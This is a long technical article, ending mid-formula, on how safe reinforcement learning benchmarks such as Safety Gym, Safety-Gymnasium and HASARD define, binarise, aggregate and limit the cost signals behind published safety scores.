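# How safe reinforcement learning benchmarks define and weight cost signals

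## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost signal

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how a program can learn by trial and error without doing unacceptable harm, during training or after it. Researchers compare their methods on benchmarks, which are simulated worlds with standard tasks and scoring rules. These benchmarks usually measure safety with a cost signal, a number that the simulator returns at each step to record unsafe behaviour, separately from the number that records success at the task. A published safety score summarises many of these cost values, so its meaning depends on how the benchmark's designers defined them.

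In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent. In these benchmarks, it is usually the controller of a simulated robot or car. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as sensor readings, and chooses an action. The simulator then advances and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that is high when the robot or car makes progress on its task. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from reset to end. In Safety Gym, a benchmark whose design much of the field followed, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps by default. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

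Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, which includes trying bad actions. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's launch post for the benchmark of the same name, describes a factory robot arm that flails at random when it starts learning to assemble widgets, with people standing nearby. In a simulator, the flailing hurts nobody. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), who introduced the benchmark in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected that some settings, especially those where AI systems interact with people, would prove too hard to simulate well and that training would move into the real world. They wanted a way to measure safety before that happened.

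### The constrained Markov decision process

The textbook model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions to the reward, and a limit for each. In their experiments Ray and colleagues used a version with a single cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

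Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and c_t is the aggregate cost at step t, which combines the costs of all kinds of hazard. The sum of c_t over an episode is the episode cost, and d is the cost limit. 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over the episodes that the policy could produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average episode cost is at most d.

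Two features of this formula matter for everything that follows. It sets a threshold, so with a limit of 25 a policy that averages 24 and a policy that averages 3 both pass, and the second gets no credit for the difference. Ray and colleagues defend this on the ground that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes a system usefully safer. The formula also constrains an average. Nine episodes with no cost and a tenth with a cost of 250 average exactly 25. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about industrial control, where the cost might record an overheated vessel: the constraint does not forbid any single violation, it only keeps the expected cost down over many episodes. (Other constraints, on the probability of a high total or on the worst episodes, exist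 and come up later.)

Theoretical work often discounts future costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1, whereas many benchmark tasks set the limit on the plain sum, as Lim and Yoo (2026) point out in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps comes to about 2.5 after discounting with γ = 0.99, so a limit is hard to interpret or compare across papers without knowing which sum it applies to.

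### Why keep cost apart from reward?

The obvious alternative is to subtract a fine from the reward whenever something unsafe happens and train as usual. OpenAI's launch post gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine at the start and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the more profitable policy. The post proposes setting an acceptable collision rate instead and letting the training algorithm adjust the fine until the car meets that rate.

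Ray and colleagues objected to a fixed penalty for two reasons. First, nobody can compute the right penalty from the safety requirement before training. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not guarantee safety during training. They also pointed out that engineers ordinarily state safety requirements as hazards to avoid and do not trade them off against performance.

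An experiment in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) supports the first objection. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone narrower than that circle. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty coefficient of 1, while a coefficient of 5 kept costs low but the robot never learned to earn reward.

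A finer search might have found a good value between 1 and 5, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that in some problems no such value exists. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x reaches its maximum of 1 and violates the constraint. For any c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is as large as it can be. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no coefficient gives π/6.

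Two families of training method recur in benchmark results. A Lagrangian method multiplies the cost by an adjustable coefficient, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. The multiplier rises while the average episode cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed, looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within the limit. The Lagrange multiplier tends to overshoot and oscillate, which leads agents to break the limit during training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) reduced this problem by damping the multiplier's movements. CPO relies on approximations that can let the cost drift above the limit. Both methods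 measure harm only by the simulator's cost.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026), a more recent benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, compares two ways of training PPO, a standard algorithm. The version that simply subtracted cost from reward kept its episode cost under 25 in 50% of the cases, and the Lagrangian version did so in 96%. Part of that gap arises because only the Lagrangian version is given 25 as a target, though being able to set such a target is more or less the argument for constraints. The Lagrangian version also gave up reward to comply, earning the highest reward of any safe method in only 2 of the 24 cases.

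Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements that are not negotiable, but grant that a penalty may fit better where the aim is only to discourage something and no clear threshold exists. It is unclear which case applies to a benchmark that permits an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, since such a limit looks more like a budget than a prohibition.

Ray and colleagues also responded to a critique from AI alignment, the study of how to make systems act as their users intend. Critics say that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues answered that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that a cost for striking a human stays relevant whatever the robot is building. This answer is reasonable, but it does not settle how much worse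 a hard blow is than a light one. A constraint spares the designer from weighing harm against reward, but adding up the costs still weighs harms against each other, because one unit of cost counts the same whatever caused it.

Safety Gym defines costs but sets no limit on them. Ray and colleagues leave the limit to "the human designer of the system". They chose d = 25 for their own experiments, and later researchers have continued to use that value. Tomilin and colleagues used it in 2026, as did Lim and Yoo.

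### Three benchmarks

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. In each of its 18 standard environments with constraints, one of three simulated robots has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box in a cluttered arena whose layout changes every episode. The clutter comes in five kinds: hazards (dangerous circles on the floor with no physical substance), vases (small blocks representing fragile objects), pillars (rigid obstacles), buttons the robot should not press, and gremlins (moving objects).

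Safety Gym's successor is Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built at Peking University after a software library that Safety Gym relied on fell out of support. They kept much of the original design and added robots, speed limits, multi-agent tasks and tasks solved from camera images. Tomilin and colleagues describe it as the most widely used safety benchmark for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as motor forces rather than choices from a fixed set.

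*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) is a driving simulator that builds road maps from standard blocks or imports recorded traffic, which gives an agent a practically endless supply of scenes. Its safety task scatters traffic cones and broken-down vehicles across the road, adds a cost of 1 for a crash, and lets the car drive on.

### From an event to a score

Five choices lie between something going wrong in the simulator and the safety score in a paper.

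1. Somebody decides what counts as an event. The easier Goal environments in Safety Gym contain a vase that the robot can hit at no cost.
2. The event needs a size. An indicator cost is 1 if anything unsafe happened in the step and 0 otherwise, and this is the default in Safety Gym. A graded cost grows with a physical quantity such as speed or depth of intrusion; in one CRAX task, a foot that lands well inside a forbidden zone costs more than a foot that grazes its edge.
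3. When several kinds of hazard are present, their costs have to become one number. Safety Gym can add them up or return a 1 if any of them is above zero. A designer could also apply severity weights, factors that make one kind of event count for more than another.
4. Cost then accumulates over time. Simulators return it step by step, so the total depends on how long an unsafe condition lasts as well as on how often one begins.
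5. Finally, the researcher compares the total with a limit or reduces it to a summary. Besides the average episode cost, Ray and colleagues report the cost rate, which is all cost incurred in training divided by the number of training steps. With 1,000-step episodes, a limit of 25 corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025.

Severity is how much harm an event does, as distinct from how often or how long it happens. It can be included at the second or third choice. If it is included at neither, the later choices cannot recover it.

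Suppose a Safety Gym user builds an arena with vases and pillars and keeps the default costs. In one episode the robot brushes a vase, and in another it rams a pillar at full speed. The simulator returns a cost of 1 for the step in both cases. If each contact lasts a single step and the robot incurs no other cost, both episodes have a total cost of 1.

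## From physical contact to a cost of 0 or 1

Safety Gym's simulator has enough information to distinguish the brush against the vase from the collision with the pillar. It tracks the position and speed of every object, and it computes the forces between touching objects to work out how they move. The function that calculates costs uses only part of this information, and a default setting then discards most of what the function measures.

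The default settings are in *engine.py*, Safety Gym's main source file. In *CAL*, Zifan Wu (2024) published a modified copy of that code, including the cost function, alongside a new training method. The copy changes some task layouts, but its cost rules match those that Safety-Gymnasium documents for the same objects.

### What triggers a cost

Each step in Safety Gym consists of ten physics simulation steps, and the cost function runs once, after the last of them. It first goes through the simulator's list of contacts, which are pairs of objects touching at that moment. For each contact between the robot and a vase, pillar, gremlin or wrong button, the function adds a cost coefficient, which is 1.0 by default for all four. It then reads the speed of each vase and measures the robot's distance from the centre of each hazard zone.

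The table gives the default rules for every kind of object. The last two rows come from Safety-Gymnasium.

| Object | What triggers a cost | Value before conversion to 0 or 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard zone | The robot's reference point is inside the circle | 1.0 × (radius − distance from the centre), in metres |
| Vase, by contact | The robot touches the vase | 1.0 for each point of contact |
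| Vase, by speed | The vase moves at 0.0001 m/s or faster | 1.0 × speed in m/s |
| Vase, by displacement | The vase is more than 0.001 m from where it started | Off by default (coefficient 0) |
| Pillar | The robot touches the pillar | 1.0 for each point of contact |
| Gremlin | The robot and the gremlin touch | 1.0 for each point of contact |
| Wrong button | The robot touches a button other than the target | 1.0 for each point of contact |
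| Boundary wall | The robot crosses the line outwards | 1 |
| Fixed wall | The robot touches the wall | 1 |

For a hazard zone, the function measures the distance to a single reference point on the robot's body, so the rest of the body can overlap the circle at no cost. Doggo, the four-legged robot, could put a foot well inside a zone at no cost as long as its torso stayed outside. The function also ignores height and speed, so leaping over a zone incurs the same cost per step as walking through it.

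Vases have two active tests, one for contact and one for speed. The speed test covers every vase in the arena. A vase that the robot has hit and left behind keeps generating cost until it has almost stopped, and so does a vase knocked by another vase. Spinning does not count, although according to a comment in the code, rotational speed should also be penalized but would need its own coefficient.

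The speed threshold of 0.0001 m/s (0.1 mm/s) is far too low to indicate damage. According to comments in *engine.py*, the thresholds for vases are meant to reduce noise. The simulator's contacts are slightly soft, so vases sink into the floor by a small amount that varies over time. The threshold stops this drift from counting as an unsafe event.

With the displacement test off, a vase generates no cost once it is at rest and the robot is no longer touching it, even if it is now a metre from where it started. The vases are supposed to be fragile, but they cannot break in the simulator, so there is no lasting damage to count. With the test on, the function would compare each vase's current position with its starting position at every step, so a vase pushed two millimetres out of place would generate a cost at every step until the end of the episode, unless something pushed it back.

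For pillars, the function adds 1.0 for every point of contact, regardless of the force of the contact or the speed of the robot. The number of points depends mostly on the shapes that meet, so a gentle push with a flat surface can touch at several points and have a higher graded cost than a hard blow with a corner.

The function can also miss a collision because it checks contacts only after the tenth physics step. If the robot hits a pillar and bounces off within those ten steps, the contact is no longer on the list and the cost is zero, even though a gentle lean against the pillar would produce a nonzero cost. The speed test would still detect a vase hit this way, because the vase would be moving, but pillars do not move. It is unclear how often this happens in practice.

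The robot itself also has to be one of the two objects in contact. In the Push tasks, the function therefore adds no cost when the box that the robot is pushing hits a pillar. Pushing the box through a hazard zone also adds no cost, as long as the robot's reference point stays outside the zone.

Gremlins are small blocks that travel in circles with a radius of 0.3 m. The cost function assigns the same cost whether the robot drives into a gremlin or a gremlin runs into a stationary robot. *engine.py* also contains settings for near misses, with a distance threshold of 0.2 m and a coefficient of 1.0 for coming closer than that. The cost function in Wu's copy never uses them, so a gremlin that misses the robot by a millimetre adds no cost.

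The robot presses a button by touching it. After it presses the correct button, the simulator picks the next target and starts a ten-step pause. During the pause, the buttons disappear from the robot's sensors and a wrong press adds no cost, as Safety-Gymnasium also documents. The pause presumably gives the robot time to move off the old target, which may now be a wrong button. Force would not be a useful measure of severity here, because the harm from a wrong press depends on what the button controls, and neither benchmark specifies that.

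Safety-Gymnasium uses boundary walls in its Circle tasks, where the robot earns reward for following a circular path. These walls are lines that the robot can pass through. Level 1 has two and level 2 has four, and crossing one outwards incurs a cost of 1 at any speed. Fixed walls are solid and represent real obstacles in the more elaborate camera-based tasks. Touching one also incurs a cost of 1. Safety Gym has solid walls too, but *engine.py* describes them as barriers with no constraint attached, so hitting them incurs no cost.

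### Objects that are free to hit

All of Safety Gym's constraints are off by default. OpenAI warns in the documentation that adding an obstacle to a scene does not add the matching constraint, which has its own setting. In the example that follows, a car pushes a box around an arena with four hazard zones and four vases, and entering a zone has a cost but hitting a vase does not.

Some of the standard tasks work the same way. Goal1, the easier of the two constrained Goal levels, has eight hazard zones and the vase mentioned earlier that adds no cost. The table of active constraints on Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page lists "nothing" for that vase. Safety-Gymnasium also leaves the pillar in Push1 out of the cost calculation. The harder levels do include these objects in the cost. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page lists the contact and speed costs as active for vases in Goal2.

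The robot can sense the objects that carry no cost. Its observations in Goal1 include 16 readings of the direction and distance of vases, the same as in Goal2. Ray and colleagues do not explain why they put an object in the scene but left it out of the cost. They may have wanted levels 1 and 2 to have the same observation format, which lets a researcher move a policy from one to the other.

A policy could knock over the vase in every episode of Goal1 and still have a perfect safety score. This affects a good share of published results. Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six environments for researchers with limited computing power, and four of the six are versions of Goal1 or Push1.

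Tasks with the same name can also have different cost rules. In Wu's copy, a comment still describes the pillars in Push1 as unconstrained, but the setting below it turns the pillar constraint on. Episode costs for Push1 therefore measure different things in Wu's copy and in the original.

### The setting that removes the grades

After computing all its values, the cost function checks a setting called constrain_indicator, which is True by default. If the setting is on, the function replaces every positive value with 1 and leaves zeros as they are, both in the cost for each kind of hazard and in the aggregate cost. Ray and colleagues state that all their benchmark environments use indicator costs. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which connects Safety Gym to the company's training library, describes the same behaviour.

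The effect is easiest to see with a hazard zone. Let R be the radius of the zone and x the robot's distance from its centre. With the default coefficient of 1.0, the graded cost inside the zone is

$$c_{\text{graded}} = R - x$$

and the indicator cost is 1 whenever this is above zero. The default radius is 0.3 m. A robot 0.29 m from the centre is one centimetre inside the edge and has a graded cost of 0.01. At the centre, the graded cost is 0.30, which is thirty times as high. With the indicator on, both robots have a cost of 1.

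The ratio depends on how close the first robot is to the edge, and would be 300 if the robot were a millimetre inside. It also depends on the task, because Wu's copy keeps a radius of 0.3 m for the Push tasks but uses 0.2 m for the Goal tasks, where the original comparison gives a ratio of 20.

For a vase, the graded speed cost is the speed in metres per second. A nudge that moves the vase just faster than the threshold has a speed cost of about 0.0001, and a blow that moves it at 1 m/s has a speed cost of 1. The indicator assigns both the same cost, even though their speed costs differ by a factor of about 10,000.

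Turning the indicator off would restore much less of this difference than the ratio suggests. If the robot touches the vase at one point in both cases, the contact test adds 1.0 each time, so the graded totals are about 1.0001 for the nudge and 2 for the blow. The blow then counts as only about twice as bad, although its kinetic energy, which grows with the square of speed, is about a hundred million times as high. Kinetic energy is an imperfect measure of damage, but a factor of two seems far too small.

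Turning the indicator off in Safety Gym doesn't show how hard the agent hit a pillar, gremlin or wrong button, because the cost function never measures this. Among the graded costs, only those based on hazard depth and vase speed reflect severity. A researcher who wanted harder collisions with pillars to incur higher costs would have to write a new rule based on contact force or impact speed.

According to Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask* page, the reference for the class that all its tasks build on, constrain_indicator is also True by default there, so every cost is 1 or 0 for a given step. The documentation also gives graded formulas for some objects. The one for hazard zones uses radius minus distance, and the one for vases multiplies speed by a coefficient. These formulas describe the values before they are converted to 1 or 0. Unless a paper reports changing the setting, its Safety-Gymnasium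 costs for these objects are 1 or 0.

OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning methods, offers both binary and graded costs for some of the Goal tasks. It includes a function for methods that learn a model of the environment, which recalculates the hazard cost from the robot's observations. By default, this function returns 0 or 1. The graded option multiplies the robot's depth inside the hazard by 10, so with a radius of 0.2 m the cost is 0.1 at one centimetre inside the edge and 2 at the centre.

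Without the factor of 10, the graded cost at the centre of a Goal zone is only 0.2 per step, so a robot could sit there for 125 steps before its episode cost reached 25. With the indicator, the episode cost reaches 25 after 25 steps. Turning off constrain_indicator while keeping the usual cost limit therefore makes the constraint much looser for hazard zones, even though the cost signal becomes more informative.

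Why did the designers make the indicator the default? The comment above the relevant lines in the code describes the step as optionally removing "shaping". In reinforcement learning, shaping means adding intermediate signals that help an agent learn, such as a small reward for each bit of progress towards a goal. A cost that rises with depth works in a similar way, since it shows the agent which direction leads out of the zone. The comment suggests that the designers saw depth and speed as aids to training rather than as measures of harm, though it is only one line. (Later sections return to what removing these signals does to learning.)

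If a hazard zone stands for an area that a robot must never enter, how far in it goes may not matter, so an indicator may be enough. An indicator is also easy to interpret, because an episode cost of 25 means that something unsafe was happening on 25 steps. A graded total of 25 could come from many shallow intrusions or from a few vases moving very fast, and its coefficients would depend on a guess about how metres of depth compare with metres per second.

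The case for a cost of 0 or 1 is stronger for zones than for collisions. Ray and colleagues write, when explaining how they measure safety during training, that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. That is plausible for a zone if every point in it is equally dangerous, but it is hard to defend for vases and pillars because collisions vary so much in force.

If the physics simulation breaks down, for example by becoming numerically unstable, Wu's copy ends the episode with a reward of −10 and records a separate cost of 1 for the error, but does not calculate the aggregate cost for that step. The Horizon Robotics code fills in missing values with 0, so an agent trained through it receives no cost for the failure. Such breakdowns are probably rare, and a software error is not in itself an unsafe act. But if an extreme collision caused the breakdown, the episode's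 safety score would omit that collision.

### Speed limits in the velocity tasks

Safety-Gymnasium also has tasks with no obstacles, in which a simulated body earns reward by moving quickly and incurs a cost for moving too quickly. The six bodies are standard ones in reinforcement learning research and include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page defines the cost as

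$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_t > v_{\text{threshold}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where v_t is the speed at step t. For most of the bodies, this is the overall horizontal speed, √(v_x² + v_y²), or the absolute value of v_x if the body can only move along one line. Running backwards too fast therefore counts as well. The Swimmer is an exception. It moves forward by wriggling, which produces sideways speed, so only its speed along the x-axis counts.

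The developers trained each body with PPO and set its speed threshold at half the highest speed it reached after training had converged. The Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner, has a threshold of 3.2096, which implies a top speed of about 6.42. It incurs no cost at a speed of 3.20 and a cost of 1 at both 3.22 and 6.42.

Half of the top speed is a sensible limit for a benchmark, because it guarantees that an agent which only maximises reward will break it. But the developers did not derive it from the speed at which a body falls over, damages itself or can no longer stop in time, so it has no connection to harm. It also depends on how well PPO performed, and a better training run would have produced a higher top speed and therefore a higher limit. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation gives the length of the runs as a million steps in the main version of the page and ten million in another.

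In the paper that introduced the benchmark, Ji and colleagues instead write that the cost "is computed as the Euclidean norm of the agent's velocities". Read literally, this means the cost equals the speed, so doubling the speed would double the cost and any movement would have a nonzero cost. In the documentation, the norm only gives the speed, which is then compared with the threshold. The paper's sentence is probably a loose description of the same rule, but someone who reimplemented the task from the paper alone could end up with a graded cost and totals that are not comparable with anyone else's.

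The thresholds have also changed between the first version of the tasks, v0, and the current one, v1.

| Body | Threshold in v0 | Threshold in v1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.37315 | 0.7402 |
| Ant | 2.5745 | 2.6222 |
| Humanoid | 2.3475 | 1.4149 |
| Walker2d | 1.7075 | 2.3415 |
| Half Cheetah | 2.8795 | 3.2096 |
| Swimmer | 0.04845 | 0.2282 |

From v0 to v1, the Ant's threshold barely changed, the Hopper's doubled, the Swimmer's rose to nearly five times its old value, and the Humanoid's fell by about 40%. Because each step's cost is either 0 or 1, these changes can alter the cost of every step in an episode. A Humanoid that runs at a steady speed of 2 for 1,000 steps has an episode cost of 0 in v0 and 1,000 in v1.

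## Combining kinds of hazard and setting the limit

A velocity task has a single kind of cost, but most navigation tasks have two or three. In Safety Gym's Goal2, the robot must avoid hazard zones and vases. Push2 has hazard zones and pillars, and the Button tasks have hazard zones, gremlins and wrong buttons. The simulator combines these costs into one number per step, and the researcher sets a limit on the total for an episode.

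### Adding the costs or flagging the step

At every step, Safety Gym returns a separate cost for each kind of unsafe interaction as well as the aggregate cost. Ray and colleagues describe two ways to form the aggregate. If c_{k,t} is the cost of kind k at step t, the aggregate is either the sum over all kinds or an indicator of whether any of them is positive:

$$c_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_k c_{k,t} \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_t^{\text{any}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } c_{k,t} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

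For their experiments they chose the indicator and folded all safety requirements into a single constraint.

If the robot touches a vase and a pillar in the same step, and each contact has an indicator cost of 1, the costs sum to 2 but the aggregate indicator is 1. Safety Gym returns the aggregate indicator by default, so a user who wants the sum has to add the separate costs.

Vases have one cost for contact and another for speed, so a vase that the robot touches and pushes adds 2 to the sum, while a pillar never adds more than 1. If the vase in the example moves, the sum is 3. The doubling probably comes from testing vases twice, not from a judgment about how bad it is to hit one.

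The aggregate indicator avoids the double counting and is easy to read, because it cannot exceed 1 per step. However, a second hazard in the same step adds no cost, so a robot already inside a hazard zone can hit a vase without raising the cost of that step. In Goal2, which has both hazard zones and vases, a policy that does two unsafe things at once has a lower episode cost than one that does them in turn. How much this matters depends on how often hazards coincide, which average episode cost does not measure.

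### Equal weights as an exchange rate

Both rules treat one unit of cost from any hazard like one unit from any other. A more general aggregate would be

$$c_t = \sum_k w_k\, c_{k,t}$$

where w_k is the severity weight of kind k. The ratio of two weights works as an exchange rate. If gremlins had a weight of 5 and wrong buttons a weight of 1, one step touching a gremlin would cost as much as five steps on a wrong button. When every weight is 1, one step trades for one step.

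In a custom arena with both pillars and buttons, one policy might average 20 steps per episode against a pillar and 5 on a wrong button, while another averages 5 against a pillar and 20 on a wrong button. If the contacts never coincide, both policies have an episode cost of 25 and both meet a limit of 25. A Lagrangian method also treats the two kinds of contact alike, because it applies the same multiplier to each unit of cost. Other things being equal, it will favour any change that removes two steps against a pillar and adds one on a wrong button. Whether that change improves safety depends on what the button does, since ringing a bell is far less serious than starting a machine that somebody is repairing.

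There is some case for equal weights in Safety Gym because its objects are abstract. No fact determines how much worse a gremlin is than a button, so any other weights would look arbitrary too. But equal weights are still a choice, and weighing one harm against another raises the same difficulty that Ray and colleagues saw in fixing a penalty before training.

The simulator still outputs the separate costs, so a researcher can log them. A paper could then report that a policy averaged 18 steps in hazard zones and 9 steps touching vases, with an aggregate of 25 because 2 steps involved both. Readers could apply their own weights to these figures, but they would be rescoring a policy that had learned under equal weights. If a paper reports only the aggregate, readers have to rerun the experiment even to rescore the policy.

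A suite can also constrain each kind of hazard separately. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-system tasks, gives each type of cost its own budget and Lagrange multiplier, so a low cost of one type cannot offset an excess of another.

### What a limit of 25 permits

Ray and colleagues list the limit of 25 among their training settings, alongside the size of the neural networks, and do not derive it from any estimate of risk. It has become a convention anyway. In October 2026, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* still used it on both Goal and velocity tasks for every method in its comparison except one, which aims for zero cost by design.

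With the aggregate indicator and episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. In every episode, the robot may press against a pillar for 25 steps or bump into things 25 separate times. Ray and colleagues open their paper with the example of robots that should never injure people while learning. If each injury had a cost of 1, the limit would have to be 0 to match that requirement.

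The limit applies only to the average cost, and costs can vary widely between episodes during training. *Saute RL* (2022) reports averages and quantiles of the safety cost for a task in which a car-like robot drives to a series of goals. The damped Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues averaged 13.72 and CPO averaged 16.75, both well within a limit of 25. Yet with the Lagrangian method, about one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more. With CPO, the worst 1% of episodes had costs of 73 or more. These figures come from training, when the agent is still exploring, so a finished policy may be less erratic.

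The same limit can also be loose in one task and severe in another. In the car task from *Saute RL*, an unconstrained agent had an average cost of 19.88, so a limit of 25 would not have restricted it. Ji and colleagues measured average costs between 942 and 981 for unconstrained methods on versions of the Half Cheetah velocity task in which several agents share control of one body. A limit of 25 there requires eliminating about 97% of the unsafe steps.

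The choice of limit also affects rankings. Ray and colleagues propose ranking every agent over the limit below every agent under it, whatever their rewards. They apply this rule strictly for a single task but allow for noise when they average over many tasks.

### How restrictive a limit is

The value of a cost limit does not show how much reward an agent has to give up to meet it. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured this on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with the simplest robot, Point, and four Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed penalty coefficients between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per coefficient, and recorded the final reward and cost.

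The results form a Pareto frontier, the curve of the highest reward achievable at each level of cost. Its slope is the extra reward the agent can gain per unit increase in allowed cost. Where the curve is steep, tightening the limit slightly reduces reward a lot, and Spoor and colleagues call such a limit restrictive. Where the curve is flat, the agent can become safer with almost no loss of reward.

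The slope can change several times within one task. For the Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and steep again beyond that. Spoor and colleagues also trained agents against actual limits, and the Hopper's results fit this pattern. When they raised its limit from 25 to 400, the average cost under a standard Lagrangian method rose from 24.5 to 357.8, while the reward stayed at about 1,683. In PointGoal1, raising the limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled the same method's reward, from 6.6 to 22.8.

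PointGoal1 also shows how sharp the threshold is. None of the three methods that Spoor and colleagues compared kept the average cost within 25. A well-chosen fixed coefficient averaged 25.48 and the standard Lagrangian method 25.52, so both exceeded the limit by about half an unsafe step per episode. On a strict reading of Ray and colleagues' rule, both results rank below an agent with a reward of 6.6 and a cost of 9.1, although their rewards were more than three times as high.

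The best method can also depend on the limit. On the Hopper, the standard Lagrangian method did best at a limit of 25 and the damped version did best at 400. On the Ant, the order was reversed. Some of these differences are much smaller than the variation between runs: at a limit of 400, the damped version's reward on the Ant averaged 2,204 with a standard deviation of 4,392. The general finding that no method is best at every limit seems more reliable than the finding of which method is best at each one. Because results vary so much between runs, a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual policies that exceed it. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need to meet.

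They observe that people often set the limit arbitrarily, and they recommend testing each task at two or three limits, taken from steep and flat parts of its curve. The recommended limits are 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, 50 and 150 for PointButton1, and 5, 200 and 400 for the Hopper. The usual limit of 25 is not recommended for any of the eight tasks.

This should make comparisons between algorithms fairer, but the recommended limits reflect the trade-off between reward and cost and are unrelated to harm. A limit of 400 lets the Hopper exceed its speed threshold on 400 steps of an episode that lasts at most 1,000. The shapes of the curves also depend partly on the training algorithm. Spoor and colleagues got different shapes in preliminary runs with SAC, another standard algorithm.

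### Cost rules in three other suites

Other benchmarks could choose different weights. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) collects tasks from earlier papers into 16 environments that run on a free physics engine. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with drones, robot arms and new kinds of hazard. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks built on the Doom video game engine, where the agent must work from the screen image. The table gives some of their cost rules.

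| Suite | Task or hazard | What adds cost | Does the cost grow with harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Gather | Touching a bomb | No |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Run | Crossing a side boundary, or exceeding a speed threshold | No |
| GUARD | 3D hazards | Entering a floating sphere | No |
| GUARD | Ghosts | Touching or entering an area that follows the robot | No |
| HASARD | Collateral Damage | Killing a neutral character | Only with the number killed |
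| HASARD | Precipice Plunge | Losing health in a fall | Yes, with the height of the fall |
| HASARD | Detonator's Dilemma | Killing a neutral character, or losing health | Yes, with an explicit weight |

Gronauer describes no severity weights but gives each environment its own limit. In the Gather tasks, where the robot collects apples and avoids bombs, unconstrained agents exceeded the limit by factors of 2.5 to 4.8. The plotted costs suggest a limit of roughly 0.2, or one bomb in every five episodes if touching a bomb costs 1, which is far stricter than 25 unsafe steps per episode. Setting different limits for different tasks can thus make touching a bomb count as worse than crossing a line, although the limit here may simply reflect how rarely the robot meets a bomb. Per-task limits cannot weight hazards within the same task, however. In Run, leaving the track and going too fast both add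 to one total, so the robot can trade one for the other.

GUARD's ghosts are circles or spheres that move slowly towards the robot. Zhao and colleagues apply the same cost rule to them as to stationary hazards, although ghosts are harder to avoid. When the researchers replaced eight stationary hazards with eight ghosts, the costs of an unconstrained agent rose markedly for every type of robot. This increase reflects the difficulty of the task rather than the damage a ghost would do.

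Zhao and colleagues also set the target cost to zero for every safe method. At that limit, positive weights make no difference to which policies pass, because costs are never negative and the total is zero only if each of them is zero. However, CPO and the Lagrangian methods struggled to reach zero in these experiments, and as long as an agent incurs some cost, the weights still influence which hazards it runs into.

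HASARD is the only one of the three with costs that depend on how bad an event is, and its designers say that they meant the cost signal to reflect severity. In Precipice Plunge, the agent climbs down into a cave, and the cost is the health it loses by falling. For a drop of height h, in the game's own units, the damage is

$$D = \begin{cases} 0.1\,(h - 96) & \text{if } h > 96 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

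A drop of 106 units costs 1 and a drop of 296 units costs 20.

Even when cost is graded by severity, a limit on total cost still treats some number of small harms as equal to one large harm. The default limit in Precipice Plunge is 50, which is used up by either one drop of 596 units or fifty drops of 106 units each. Whether those are equally bad depends on what the health points stand for. For a real robot, one long fall would probably be much worse than fifty small ones, so the cost should rise more than proportionally with height.

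Detonator's Dilemma has an explicit severity weight. The agent shoots exploding barrels while neutral creatures wander among them, and its cost at each step is

$$c_t = n_t + 0.04\,(H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

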